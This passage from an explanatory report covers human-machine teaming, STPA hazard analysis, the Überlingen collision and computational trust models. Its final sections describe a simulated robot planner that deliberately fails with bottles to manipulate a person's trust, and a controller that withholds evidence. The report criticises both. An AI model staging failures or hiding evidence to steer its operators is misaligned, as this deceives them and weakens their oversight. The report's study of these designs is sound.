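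The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because Pritchett's complaint was about having to "just sit and stare" at a machine. The narrower interpretation, that people are bad at watching passively rather than at all monitoring, is more useful to a designer because it leaves an alternative to taking the job away from them. The designer can give them a more active part. Pritchett, for example, wants pilots to keep flying while automation takes over dull work, such as routine radio calls and checks of the aircraft's systems.

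She also criticises most autonomous systems for failing to detect their limits and request help. Without such requests, the supervisor has to keep watching for rare failures and recover from them quickly, using skills he seldom practises. Fong's robot was an early attempt at a system that requests help.

#### Deciding who does what

Designers create many of these mismatches by automating everything the technology allows and leaving the rest to the human. *Modeling human-automation function allocation*, by Pritchett, Kim and Feigh, explains that this is a poor way to divide work because every division of tasks adds the work of coordinating them. A designer therefore can't judge a division by the tasks alone.

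*Measuring human-automation function allocation*, a companion paper by the same researchers, develops measures for eight problems. These include workload, mismatches between authority and responsibility, automation that interrupts people, and divisions of work that don't form a coherent whole. A designer can apply the measures to a computer model, a realistic simulation with people or a system already in use. Testing a model first helps because changing who does what is much cheaper before anyone has built the automation.

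A designer who plans to rely on a human as the backup also needs to check that the person could do the job. According to Neogi and colleagues, a pilot must have enough time to respond, understand the situation well enough, and still have the necessary skill. If any of these is missing, the safety analysis may not be able to treat the pilot as a backup. In their example, the flight control system of an eight-rotor aircraft fails completely, and it is unclear what, if anything, the pilot could do, even with full authority.

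They expect designers to miss some hazards in any case, and to need people's help with those hazards for the foreseeable future. They therefore recommend introducing new divisions of work in stages, starting with jobs such as wildfire fighting or hurricane relief, where the people exposed to the unknown risk also stand to benefit substantially.

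## How can hazards be found when authority is shared or moves?

Before a new type of civil aircraft can fly, its manufacturer must show the regulator that the aircraft is safe. Neogi and colleagues describe two general kinds of American rule. One limits how often equipment may enter a state that could destroy the aircraft, and requires that the crew be alerted when it does. The other requires equipment to behave predictably and to let the crew intervene. Both are based on the assumption that a pilot uses the aircraft as a tool and is responsible for its safety.

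That assumption keeps the safety analysis manageable. For each failure, analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond, and they can often rely on long experience with similar cockpits. Analysts have no such experience to rely on when a pilot and a machine exchange tasks during a flight.

The team may also respond differently to the same failure depending on how authority is divided. If a pilot and a machine share three tasks and either can have authority over each, there are 2³ = 8 possible divisions. With ten tasks there are 1,024. A radio failure could be harmless under most of these divisions and dangerous under one, and investigators may not be able to reproduce the problem unless they recreate that division. Fong and colleagues gave a similar warning about their robots.

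Kopeikin and colleagues add that analysts currently study hardware, software and people separately, and do much of this work too late to influence the early design.

### Safety as a control problem

Traditional hazard analysis mainly examines what happens when a component fails. Leveson points out in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can also result from unsafe interactions between components, even when none has failed. Her accident model, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), therefore treats safety as a problem of control rather than reliability.

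In STAMP, a controller sends commands to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller also has a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, and a way of choosing commands based on that picture. If Fong's robot classifies a rock as grass, its motors and computer may be working as designed, but its process model is wrong and its command to drive on is unsafe.

Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such problems. Kopeikin and colleagues illustrate its four steps with an operator who supervises a fleet of drones:

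1. The analyst defines the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. The analyst draws the control structure. Here, a computer proposes a plan, the operator approves it, and the computer commands the drones.
3. The analyst looks for unsafe control actions. A command can be unsafe if a controller gives it, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or applies it for too long or too short a time. Here, the operator might approve a plan so late that it no longer suits the mission.
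4. The analyst works out how this could happen. The computer might update its plan so often that the operator is always reviewing a new one.

Everything in this scenario could be working as designed. One possible remedy is to stop the computer from replacing a plan under review unless that plan has become dangerous.

### Nine ways in which controllers interact

STPA can handle several controllers, but Kopeikin and colleagues think it needs more guidance on how those controllers collaborate. They define nine interactions for analysts to consider. The table lists them with informal explanations and examples chosen for this report.

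| Interaction | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lateral coordination | Controllers coordinate directly with each other | Two aircraft's collision-avoidance systems agree which will climb |
| Mutually closing control loops | Controllers help each other complete a control loop | A person identifies grass so that a robot can drive on |
| Cognitive alignment | Controllers keep their pictures of the situation consistent | A pilot and a drone agree on which road to search |
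| Shared authority | Several controllers can command the same process | A driver and a steering system both turn the wheel |
| Transfer of authority | One controller hands authority to another | A car returns the steering to its driver |
| Dynamic authority | What a controller may command changes with the situation | A system may fly the aircraft only when a crash is imminent |
| Dynamic hierarchy | Who commands whom changes | A second aircraft takes over as leader of a formation |
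| Dynamic membership | Controllers join or leave the team | A fresh drone replaces one with a weak battery |
| Dynamic connectivity | Links between controllers appear or disappear | A drone loses contact behind a mountain |

Several interactions can occur at once, and a controller may confuse them. A drone that stops responding might have left the team, or it might still be searching without a radio link. If its teammates wrongly assume it has left, they may send a replacement into the same airspace.

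The researchers also describe the structure of each interaction by seven features: the types of controller, their hierarchy, whether their aims are cooperative, how they are connected, how they exchange information, how fixed their roles are, and whether engineers designed them together.

They used this framework to classify 101 interactions in aerospace systems, from flight formations to drone light shows. Designers were using or planning to use all nine kinds of interaction. Systems not yet in service tended to have more of them than systems already in use.

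Neogi and colleagues caution that their sample may not represent aerospace systems in general, because they found most of the cases while reading about teamwork. That literature probably features unusually collaborative designs. Engineers may also have to drop some of a concept's attractive features before it enters service. The classification is good evidence that designers want these interactions, but not that future aircraft will have them.

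### Sixteen combinations from two controllers

Ordinary STPA examines one controller's command at a time. In a team, a command that is safe by itself may be dangerous when combined with another command or with a partner's failure to act. Kopeikin and colleagues therefore look for unsafe combinations of control actions.

Suppose two controllers can each give two commands. Each controller either gives or doesn't give each command, which makes 2⁴ = 16 combinations. For each combination, the analyst asks whether it could lead to a hazard. The analyst also considers eight timing cases, such as one controller starting its action before the other has finished.

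The hazard analysis covers gaps, where nobody does something necessary, and overlaps, where several controllers do the same thing. Two drones could produce both by searching the same field and leaving the next one unsearched. The analysis also covers transfers of authority and mismatches in authority.

For n controllers with m commands each, there are 2^(n × m) combinations. Three controllers with four commands each have 4,096 combinations, and five controllers with six commands each have more than a billion. The researchers' algorithm reduces the work by starting with a more abstract description and adding detail where needed.

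In a simple version, the analyst would first look at which commands the team gives, regardless of who gives them. The 16 combinations then fall into four groups.

| Commands given by anyone in the team | Combinations in the group |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1 |
| Only the first | 3 |
| Only the second | 3 |
| Both | 9 |

If the first command alone is safe no matter which controller gives it, the analyst can rule out three combinations at once. But the last group includes cases where one controller gives both commands and cases where two controllers contradict each other. An analyst who never divides that group may miss the difference between these cases.

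### Two orders for one crew

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo aircraft approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. The air traffic controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, while the Boeing's system told its crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's crew followed their system, so both aircraft descended and collided, killing all 71 people on board.

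The analysis of combinations can treat the air traffic controller and the Tupolev's collision-avoidance system as two controllers, each with the commands "climb" and "descend". In seven of the 16 combinations, at least one of the two orders the crew to climb and descend at the same time. The table shows the other nine, assuming that the Boeing is already descending.

| | System silent | System orders a climb | System orders a descent |
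|---|---|---|---|
| **Air traffic controller silent** | Safety depends on the Boeing's descent | The aircraft separate | Both descend |
| **Air traffic controller orders a climb** | The aircraft separate | The aircraft separate | Opposite orders |
| **Air traffic controller orders a descent** | Both descend | Opposite orders, as at Überlingen | Both descend |

The Tupolev was ordered both to descend and to climb. Descending could have separated the aircraft if the Boeing had stayed level, and climbing could have done so once the Boeing was descending. An analyst who examined each order separately might therefore have approved both.

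The accident involved several of the nine interactions. The two collision-avoidance systems coordinated with each other but not with the air traffic controller, who didn't know what they had ordered and whose model of the situation no longer matched theirs. In practice, he and the Tupolev's system shared authority over the plane's crew, who had seconds to choose between conflicting orders. Timing mattered too, because the order to climb came after the order to descend.

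Bad interaction between working components was only part of what went wrong at Überlingen. The air traffic controller was also working alone at two workstations, and maintenance had disabled some of his equipment. But repairing the equipment wouldn't have settled which of two conflicting orders a crew should follow.

International rules now require crews to follow the collision-avoidance system. This arbitration rule makes the Überlingen combination safe if the crew obeys and there is still time, but it doesn't make every combination in the table safe. If the system wrongly orders a descent while the air traffic controller orders a climb, following the system sends both aircraft down. The rule therefore depends on the two aircraft's systems reliably choosing opposite directions.

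This exercise can't show that the method would have prevented the accident, since it is easy to choose the right controllers and commands after a collision. The extension also wasn't strictly necessary to find the conflict. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (2023) lists control conflicts among the causes that ordinary STPA already helps analysts consider. However, an analyst who works through the combinations is less likely to overlook one.

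### Did the extended method find anything new?

Kopeikin's *System-Theoretic Safety Analysis for Teams of Collaborative Controllers* turns these ideas into a method called STPA-Teaming. The method adds the nine interactions to the control structure, searches for unsafe combinations, and then looks for their causes.

In STPA-Teaming, analysts look for causes first within each controller and then in the collaboration between controllers. For the Überlingen collision, an analyst might first ask why the air traffic controller would order a descent, and answer that he expected the Boeing to stay level. The analyst would then ask why that expectation was wrong, and find that there was no link between him and the collision-avoidance systems. Analysts then consider other causes, such as faulty sensors, much as they do in ordinary STPA.

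Kopeikin tested STPA-Teaming on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft that had already undergone a hazard analysis. He reports that it found causal factors the earlier analysis had missed.

This is encouraging, but a second analysis can build on the first, and another careful search might have found new factors even with the old method. Extra factors are useful only if they are realistic and the designer can address them. A fairer test would give the same system to two groups of equally experienced analysts, each using a different one of the two methods, and have independent experts judge the findings without knowing which group produced them.

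In *System-Theoretic Process Analysis of a Novel Airborne Laser Communication System*, Bishop applied STPA-Teaming to aircraft that communicate by laser, which need a clear line of sight and must point at each other precisely while they move. She found that component failures, poor control within one aircraft, and poor coordination between aircraft could break the link. Her study suggests that the method can be useful beyond human-machine teams. The study comes from the same university, though, and Leveson supervised both theses, so it isn't an independent test.

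Designers can also use STPA before they decide who does what. *Designing Safe Highly Automated Human-Machine Systems Using an STPA-Based Approach* (Poh, Leveson and Copeland, 2025) first derives the control responsibilities that safe flight requires, then compares ways to divide them between the pilot and the automation. This addresses the complaint that safety analysis comes too late.

### Checking the conditions for coordination

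*Engineering safe human-autonomy teaming using STPA-coordination* (Pennington, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses another extension of STPA. STPA-Coordination examines nine elements of coordination, including authority, communication, predictability and common understanding. These differ from the nine interactions in STPA-Teaming.

An analyst applying STPA-Teaming to Überlingen would examine what happens if one controller orders a climb and the other a descent. With STPA-Coordination, the analyst would check whether everyone knew who had authority and understood the situation in the same way. STPA-Teaming is better suited to finding a specific dangerous combination, but STPA-Coordination may be better at finding problems that don't involve conflicting commands, such as an operator who can't predict what a drone will do next.

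Stensrud and colleagues found problems of this kind when they applied STPA-Coordination to the Norwegian drone course where trainees confused orders with requests. Alerts such as "new detection" sometimes overwhelmed the trainees, who then missed cues or responded late. They were also unsure which sensor a drone would prioritise and whether it would continue an earlier task. The drones' fallback procedures worked reliably when a link failed or a battery ran low, so the difficulty was partly that trainees didn't know what to expect from drones that were working correctly.

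The researchers identified breakdowns in all nine elements, but their study doesn't establish their claim that the method provided a completeness informal methods couldn't achieve. Observers had seen many of the problems before the analysis began, so the method may have organised known hazards more than it found new ones. Analysts given nine headings are also likely to find something to put under each.

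### Proving that a design meets its requirements

Formal verification uses mathematics to prove that a model of a system meets a stated requirement. Unlike a test, which covers only the situations that somebody tries, a proof can cover every situation in the model.

In NASA's research programme, Collins Aerospace, the Florida Institute of Technology and Soar Technologies applied this to a human pilot with an automated co-pilot. Neogi and colleagues report that the researchers included the pilot in the model and assigned requirements to each part of the team. The researchers then used a program called AGREE to check that the whole system would meet its requirements if each part met its own. They also translated the co-pilot's software into a form that another program, nuXmv, could check for selected safety properties.

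In a simplified example of the first kind of proof, with invented numbers, a faulty position sensor must stop influencing a landing within 10 seconds.

| Step | Required time | Time if the pilot is slow |
|---|---|---|
| The computer detects the fault and alerts the pilot | 2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| The pilot decides to disable the sensor | 5 seconds | 8 seconds |
| The computer disables it | 1 second | 1 second |
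| Total | 8 seconds | 11 seconds |

The design meets its requirement if each partner responds within the time in the second column. If the pilot takes 8 seconds, the team fails even though the computer has met its requirement. The proof is still valid, but its assumption about the pilot's response time is false. An engineer can test whether the computer always responds within 2 seconds, but a pilot's response time varies with training, fatigue and whatever else is happening.

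The approach is still useful in practice. It makes engineers state their assumptions about the human explicitly, and the researchers could catch conflicts between assumptions when they changed the partners' roles. They could also add component faults to the model and examine their effects on the team.

#### A co-pilot that learns

The researchers also built a co-pilot that learned when a pilot wanted alerts about disagreements between position sensors during landing. The pilot's reactions changed the scores for alerting and for staying silent. In a 50-trial test with scripted reactions, the scores settled after about 35 trials, at around 1.70 for alerting and −1.60 for staying silent.

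False alarms fell when the co-pilot could learn separate preferences for different kinds of error and phases of flight, but the final values depended on the starting values, and the researchers had no firm rule for when to stop training. They proved that one of their example systems met its requirements even with such a learning function. This kind of proof can show that the system stays within the specified limits, but not that it has learned what a real pilot wants, especially if it was trained only with a script.

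### When the model leaves something out

A formal proof covers only the situations in its model. For example, if a model of the Überlingen collision left out the air traffic controller but included two perfectly coordinated collision-avoidance systems and two crews that obeyed them, a program might prove that the aircraft never collide.

A team at Iowa State University developed STPA+ to address this gap. Neogi and colleagues explain that engineers can use it to find omissions caused by wrong safety constraints, poorly constrained process models and badly designed controllers, and correct them before formal verification. It makes more sense to combine the two methods than to choose between them, using hazard analysis to improve the model and then formal verification to prove that it meets its requirements.

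However, STPA+ still depends on people recognising what is missing. An analyst can examine all 16 combinations of two controllers and two commands and still miss a third controller.

These hazard analyses also don't estimate how often an accident will happen. STPA can reveal that an operator may end up constantly reviewing new plans, but not whether this will happen once a week or once in ten years. American aviation rules require designers to limit the rate of dangerous equipment failures, so designers still need reliability data. For failures of collaboration, the data would have to come from simulations with real crews and from operating experience. A few uneventful flights are weak evidence of how often a rare combination of events will occur.

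The US Federal Aviation Administration has published a study of the method, *Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024), but notes that the report isn't agency policy. Neogi and colleagues argue that regulators need accepted ways to analyse collaborative control before aircraft that depend on it enter service.

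## How much should each partner trust the other?

A hazard analysis may conclude that a pilot has to notice a fault within five seconds. How much he trusts the automation affects whether he is looking at the right display when the fault occurs.

Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, whether a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Trust differs from reliance, which is what the person actually does, and from reliability, which is how often the machine gets the task right.

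An operator supervising four robots might have no time to check one he distrusts, and so rely on it anyway. He might also trust a robot with a failing sensor because it hasn't hit anything yet. According to *Trust in automation*, trust guides reliance particularly when complexity or unexpected events keep people from fully understanding a machine.

Other researchers define trust as an intention to rely on someone, which is closer to behaviour. *Trust Us* connects the two definitions by suggesting that people form the intention by weighing the attitude against the risk they perceive. For example, someone whose attitude to a robot stays the same might let it carry a plastic bottle but not a wine glass.

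### Too much trust and too little

Calibrated trust matches how reliable the partner is at a given task. A robot might deserve high trust for steering but low trust for telling rock from grass, so a single trust level would not fit the whole robot.

Too much trust leads to misuse, where people rely on a machine in conditions it can't handle, and too little leads to disuse, where they reject help that would have been useful. Lee and See point out that reliance is often a matter of degree. For example, an operator can let a robot drive and still glance at its camera every few seconds.

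In Fong and colleagues' theory, each partner depends on the other's judgement, so each has to trust the other. A robot that trusts its operator too much follows careless answers, and one that trusts too little ignores good answers or stops asking. Alhaji, Rausch and Prilla (2020) complain in *Toward Mutual Trust Modeling in Human-Robot Collaboration* that most research covers only the human's trust in the machine. They propose a model in which the robot estimates trust on both sides as the work goes on, and they expect this to free the human from constant monitoring. That would be risky if the estimates were poor, since nobody would be watching when the robot acted on them.

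A machine's "trust" in a person is only an estimate of how likely that person is to do a task correctly, because a machine doesn't have attitudes.

### Counting successes and failures

A controller can use a person's trust only if it has a number for it. Asking for one after every action would be tiresome, so Guo and Yang (2020), in *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming*, predict it mainly from the robot's record. They represent trust by a Beta distribution, a curve over the values from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two counts, one for successes and one for failures:

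expected trust = success count ÷ (success count + failure count)

Each success adds a fixed amount to the first count and each failure adds a fixed amount to the second. The amounts can differ, because earlier studies found that a failure usually changes trust more than a success does. In the example below, both counts start at 2, a success adds 1 and a failure adds 2.

| What has happened | Success count | Failure count | Expected trust |
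|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 2 | 2 | 0.50 |
| One success | 3 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Five successes | 7 | 2 | 0.78 |
| Five successes, then a failure | 7 | 4 | 0.64 |

The robot would need seven more successes to get back to 0.78. The same failure matters less once the person has a lot of experience with the robot. After 50 successes and 10 failures, another failure lowers expected trust only from 0.70 to 0.68.

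Over time, trust settles at a level that depends on the robot's reliability and on how much each success and failure counts. If a failure counts twice as much as a success, trust settles at 0.82 for a robot that is right 90% of the time and at 0.54 for one that is right 70% of the time. The model therefore predicts that even a very experienced person's trust will stay below the robot's true reliability, unless successes and failures count equally. This would be permanent undertrust if a rating of 0.54 meant "right 54% of the time", but people may not use a rating scale that way.

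#### A test with four drones

Guo and Yang tested the model on existing data from 39 people who worked with four simulated drones. Each person steered the drones with a joystick and searched the drones' pictures for threats, but could see the display for only one task at a time. The drones' warnings were 70%, 80% or 90% reliable. Participants rated their trust after each of 100 trials.

For each participant, the model learned typical starting counts and amounts from the other 38 participants, then adjusted them using the person's own ratings from the first ten trials and every tenth trial after that. Its average prediction error was 0.072 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.101 and 0.139 for two older models.

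The comparison put the weaker rival model at a disadvantage. That model normally also uses how often the person intervenes, but Guo and Yang removed this information so that all three models used only the robot's performance. They also didn't compare their model with the simplest method, assuming that trust hasn't changed since the last rating. That method might have done well too, because most people's trust levelled off after the early trials.

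The model still needs some trust ratings, and its error rose from 0.059 with a rating every two trials to 0.085 with one every 25. It also fitted some people badly. Guo and Yang sorted participants into "Bayesian decision makers", who behaved roughly as the model predicts, "oscillators", whose trust swung, and "disbelievers", whose trust stayed low whatever the drones did. Four people reported almost no trust throughout.

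Another weakness is that the order of events does not affect the final figure. Five successes and one failure give 0.64 in any order. Yet previous experiments found that a robot's early failures left people with much lower trust than later ones did. The model also assumes that the robot's ability never changes, that each task simply succeeds or fails, and that the person learns the result at once. At least the last two assumptions fail when a software agent writes a program with a hidden fault.

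In larger teams, people can also hear about a robot from colleagues before they work with it. *TIP* (2023) addresses this case, drawing on online market systems that let buyers learn a seller's reputation from other buyers.

### Choosing actions for their effect on trust

*Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that uses a person's trust to decide what a robot should do next. The planner treats trust as the hidden part of a POMDP, the kind of model that Javdani and colleagues used for a hidden goal. The robot estimates trust from its own results and whether the person steps in, and plans several moves ahead.

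The task was to clear three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Whenever the robot reached for an object, the person could let it continue or pick up the object himself. The team scored points as follows.

| Outcome | Each bottle | Can | Glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| The robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| The robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
| The person steps in | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The researchers first collected data from 222 people online, who rated their trust from 1 to 7 after each move. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and the higher it was, the more a failure lowered it. People with less trust were more likely to step in, especially for the glass.

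A planner that ignores trust has the robot take the glass first, because it is worth the most. The trust-aware planner has the robot start with the bottles, which people don't mind it dropping, and leave the glass for last. Chen and colleagues tested both planners on 201 people online and 20 who worked with a real robot. Each person saw only one planner.

Teams scored significantly higher with the trust-aware planner, both online (p = 0.006) and with the real robot (p = 0.004). Online, people stepped in 31% less often for the glass and 54% less often for the can. With the real robot, they stepped in 71% less often for the glass and never for the can.

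#### How much of this was due to the trust model?

Average trust over time didn't differ significantly between the two planners. The trust-aware robot did better mostly because it attempted the glass at a better time. A robot that always started with the least fragile object would have done much the same without estimating trust, but the experiment didn't include such a robot. The behaviour model that included trust fitted the data only slightly better than one that left it out, even though it had more parameters to adjust.

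The scoring also helped, because a person who picked up the glass himself earned nothing, and so his caution always lost the team points. In a real kitchen, the owner of the glass might reasonably prefer to carry it.

The robot also never failed in these two experiments, so more trust could only help. Chen and colleagues used a calculation to examine the harder case, in which people trust a robot too much. If the robot drops the glass 90% of the time, letting it try would lose the team 7.8 points on average (0.1 × 3 − 0.9 × 9).

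In another simulation, the robot could fail on purpose, and the reward for each bottle was reduced to 0.3. The planner then had the robot reach for the can first, to find out how much the person trusted it. If the person let it continue, the robot deliberately failed with the bottles, which made the person likely to step in by the time it reached for the glass. Over 10,000 simulated runs, this plan scored −1.36 on average, while a plan that tried to maximize trust scored −1.65. This is a good argument against making trust itself the goal, although nobody tested the deliberate failures on people.

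### Controlling how much the machine explains

A machine can also influence trust by showing more or less of the evidence behind its advice. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) call this transparency in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*. More evidence can help a person judge the advice, but it takes longer to read.

In an online experiment, people searched 15 buildings in each of three simulated missions. Before they entered a building, a robot that was right 70% of the time recommended light or heavy armour, and they chose which to wear. A search took 3 seconds in light armour and 7 seconds in heavy armour. Half the buildings had gunmen, and anyone who met them while wearing light armour lost another 20 seconds.

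The robot had three levels of transparency. The lowest gave only the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle level added a bar showing how much danger the robot had detected, and the highest also showed seven thermal images from inside the building.

The researchers used data from 196 people to build a model in which trust and workload could each be low or high. They inferred trust from whether people followed the advice, and workload from how long they took to decide. More explanation didn't simply raise trust. In most situations, the thermal images were the most likely of the three levels of explanation to move someone from high trust to low, presumably because the images showed when the robot was wrong.

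A controller then chose the level of transparency for each building. Its designers could set how much weight it gave to correct decisions over quick ones. It never showed the images when the two had equal weight, but when correct decisions had far more weight, it showed them mainly to people it estimated to be very trusting.

#### What the controller achieved

Akash and colleagues tested three settings of the controller with two new groups of 100 and 97 people. Always showing the images led to the best but slowest decisions. Showing only the recommendation was faster but led to the worst decisions. All three controller settings fell between these extremes in decision quality and speed. The middle setting led to better but slower decisions than constant medium transparency.

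The controller therefore lets a designer choose a compromise, but it didn't improve both measures at once. Switching at random between images and no images would probably also have given intermediate results. Without that comparison, it isn't clear how much the estimates of trust and workload contributed.

There is also a problem with what the model counts as trust. When the robot recommends light armour, there is still a 30% chance of gunmen, so light armour takes 9 seconds on average (3 + 0.3 × 20), compared with 7 for heavy armour. Someone who knew how reliable the robot was and saw no other evidence would do best to wear heavy armour every time. Light armour is better only if the robot is right more than 80% of the time.

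This person has calibrated trust, but the model would mostly classify his trust as low when the robot recommended light armour and as high when it recommended heavy armour, even though his opinion of the robot hadn't changed.

### The machine's trust in the human

*Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics* (Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues, 2026) uses "natural trust" for a robot's estimate of how far someone trusts it, and "artificial trust" for the robot's assessment of someone else. In the paper's example of artificial trust, a robot helps to lay a table. If its partner often drops dishes, the robot could offer to carry them and suggest that he fetch the cutlery.

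A robot could update the fixed accuracy score in Fong's user model by keeping a success count and a failure count for each operator. But a single pair of counts would not distinguish one kind of skill from another.

A bidirectional trust model can describe both people and robots by their capabilities. Each task requires a certain level of each capability, from 0 to 1. For each capability, the robot keeps a lower and an upper limit on what the person can do. It fully trusts the person when the required level is below the lower limit and has no trust when it is above the upper limit. Between the limits, trust falls linearly. The robot then multiplies the trust values for the different capabilities.

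Suppose the robot estimates an operator's eyesight at between 0.4 and 0.8 and his knowledge of terrain at between 0.5 and 0.9. A question about a blurred picture requires 0.5 for eyesight and 0.6 for terrain. The robot's trust in each capability is 0.75, so its trust in his answer is 0.75 × 0.75 ≈ 0.56.

In the simplest version, a correct answer raises both lower limits to the level of the question. The robot's trust in him for an equally hard question jumps from 0.56 to 1, which is far too much after one answer. A wrong answer reduces that trust to zero and counts against both capabilities, even if only his eyesight was at fault. A more careful version fits the limits to many results at once. However, the evidence comes from simulations with made-up tasks rather than robots assessing people.

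#### Discounting the person in charge

A formula can easily account for doubt about the operator's answer. For example, a robot estimates a 30% chance that an obstacle is solid, and it should drive on only if the chance is below 20%. The operator says the obstacle is not solid. If he is right 80% of the time, the chance falls to about 10% and the robot drives on. If he is right only 60% of the time, the chance falls only to about 22% and the robot goes round.

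The operator may see the robot's detour as disobedience, because he has the final authority and has said the way is clear. If the detour delays the mission, he may also have to answer for it.

It helps to separate answers from orders. The robot can weigh an answer such as "That is grass" like any other evidence. If the operator says "Drive on", however, the robot's estimate of the operator's eyesight doesn't entitle it to refuse, although a safeguard approved in advance might. People don't keep answers and orders apart, and someone who says "it's clear" usually means "go". A robot that intends to discount an answer should therefore say so before it acts, so that the operator can turn the answer into an order or look again.

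Distrust can also sustain itself. A robot that takes the detour never finds out whether the obstacle was grass, so its trust in the operator doesn't rise even if the operator was right. Likewise, in Chen and colleagues' data, participants' trust stayed level or fell slightly when they stepped in, probably because they never saw whether the robot would have managed. Either partner can avoid this by testing the other where mistakes do little harm, as the trust-aware robot did with the bottles.

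### When ratings and behaviour disagree

One objection to these models is that they don't all measure the same thing. Guo and Yang predict a rating, while Akash and colleagues infer trust from compliance. In an experiment by Lyons and colleagues, participants followed a program's advice twice as often when they could see why it recommended changing a drone's route, but their compliance no longer correlated with their trust.

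The explanation apparently gave people a reason to comply that had little to do with their general attitude, which is a serious problem for a controller that treats compliance as trust. A designer who only wants people to follow good advice and reject bad advice can avoid this problem by measuring that directly. Suppose a machine is right in 80 cases out of 100. One person accepts all its advice, while another accepts 76 of the good recommendations and 4 of the bad ones. The second person complies less but makes much better use of the advice, and both differences can be measured without a questionnaire.

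Some researchers look for physical signs of trust instead. In *Cognitive modelling of visual attention captures trust dynamics in human-robot collaboration*, Goubard and Demiris use where people look. *Modelling and Measuring Trust in Human–Robot Collaboration* describes an experiment that recorded the brain activity, skin conductance, breathing and eye movements of 50 people during a game. Recording these signals doesn't interrupt anyone, but a person may also stare at a robot because it is new or the task is hard. Researchers still need another measure to tell which signals mean trust.

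Questionnaires are improving as well. *Mortal vs. Machine* (2025) presents a short scale that uses the same wording for robots and human co-workers. It separates doubts about performance from doubts about whether the partner has the right priorities, which is useful because a better sensor can address only the first.

### Do the models carry over to other tasks?

How much a person trusts a robot to carry bottles may be a poor predictor of how much they trust it to drive. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a single number for trust in the whole system may be too crude, and Guo and Yang's data come from one task that lasted about an hour.

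The capability model partly predicts how trust transfers from one task to another. In an online experiment, 284 people watched a simulated self-driving car succeed or fail at three driving tasks, then rated their trust in it for a fourth. The model predicted these ratings with an average error of 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.220 and 0.280 for two rival models. However, an error of 0.196 is more than one step on the seven-point scale that people used, and all the tasks involved the same car.

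The wider evidence is thin. Vinanzi and colleagues reviewed 101 papers with mathematical models of trust for robots. Of these, 55 tested their models only in simulation and 30 only in the real world, mostly in laboratories. The rest used online studies or a mixture. About a quarter evaluated their work partly by their own model's trust score, which can show how the score behaves but not whether it is right. Most papers compared a robot that used trust with the same robot without it. The reviewers found only two that compared their method with others from the literature, though they seem to have missed Guo and Yang's comparison.

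The review appeared in June 2026 but covers papers only up to 2023, so it leaves out recent work with AI agents. There are no known controlled tests from 2025 or 2026 of AI agents that manage trust. The closest evidence is Anthropic's data on its programming agent, which measure what people do rather than what they think. Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more often, and it would be hard to represent both in a model that uses one number for trust.

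### When the machine manages trust

The most serious objection is that a machine may be manipulating a person when it chooses its actions for their effect on his trust. The clearest case is the robot that drops bottles on purpose, giving the person false evidence so that he will do what the planner calculates is best.

Defenders of this approach can reply that the person benefits, since he saves his glass, and that he still makes the final decision. Human colleagues also manage each other's trust, for example by taking on easy jobs first. And the robot lowers trust that is too high, as calibration requires, instead of trying to make itself look good.

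The last reply is only partly right, because failing with the bottles makes the person's trust in the robot more accurate for the glass but less accurate for the bottles, which the robot can carry perfectly well. He may keep carrying bottles himself for weeks. His final decision is also worth less if the robot has arranged the evidence he bases it on.

The deception is also a poor way to score points. Chen and colleagues explain that their robot arm couldn't talk. If it could display a warning that it would probably drop the glass, and the person then took the glass and left the rest to the robot, the team would score 2.9 points under the same rules (2 for the can and 0.3 for each bottle), compared with −1.36 for the deliberate failures. Some people would ignore the warning, which would lower the average, but the gap between the two scores is large.

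A useful test is whether the method would still work if the person knew about it. A warning passes, and starting with the bottles mostly passes too, because the robot really can lift them. Deliberate failure does not pass, because it relies on Chen and colleagues' assumption that people won't expect a robot to deceive them. That assumption would no longer hold once users heard how the planner worked, and they might then dismiss a real failure as another trick.

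Control of transparency is a less clear case. Akash and colleagues' controller never shows anything false, and it is designed for good, quick decisions rather than for trust. But it can withhold the thermal images from someone who would have used them to see that the robot was wrong. A designer could let the controller choose only what appears first and give the person a button to open the images at any time. Decisions would sometimes take longer than planned, but the person could always check the robot's advice before acting on it.
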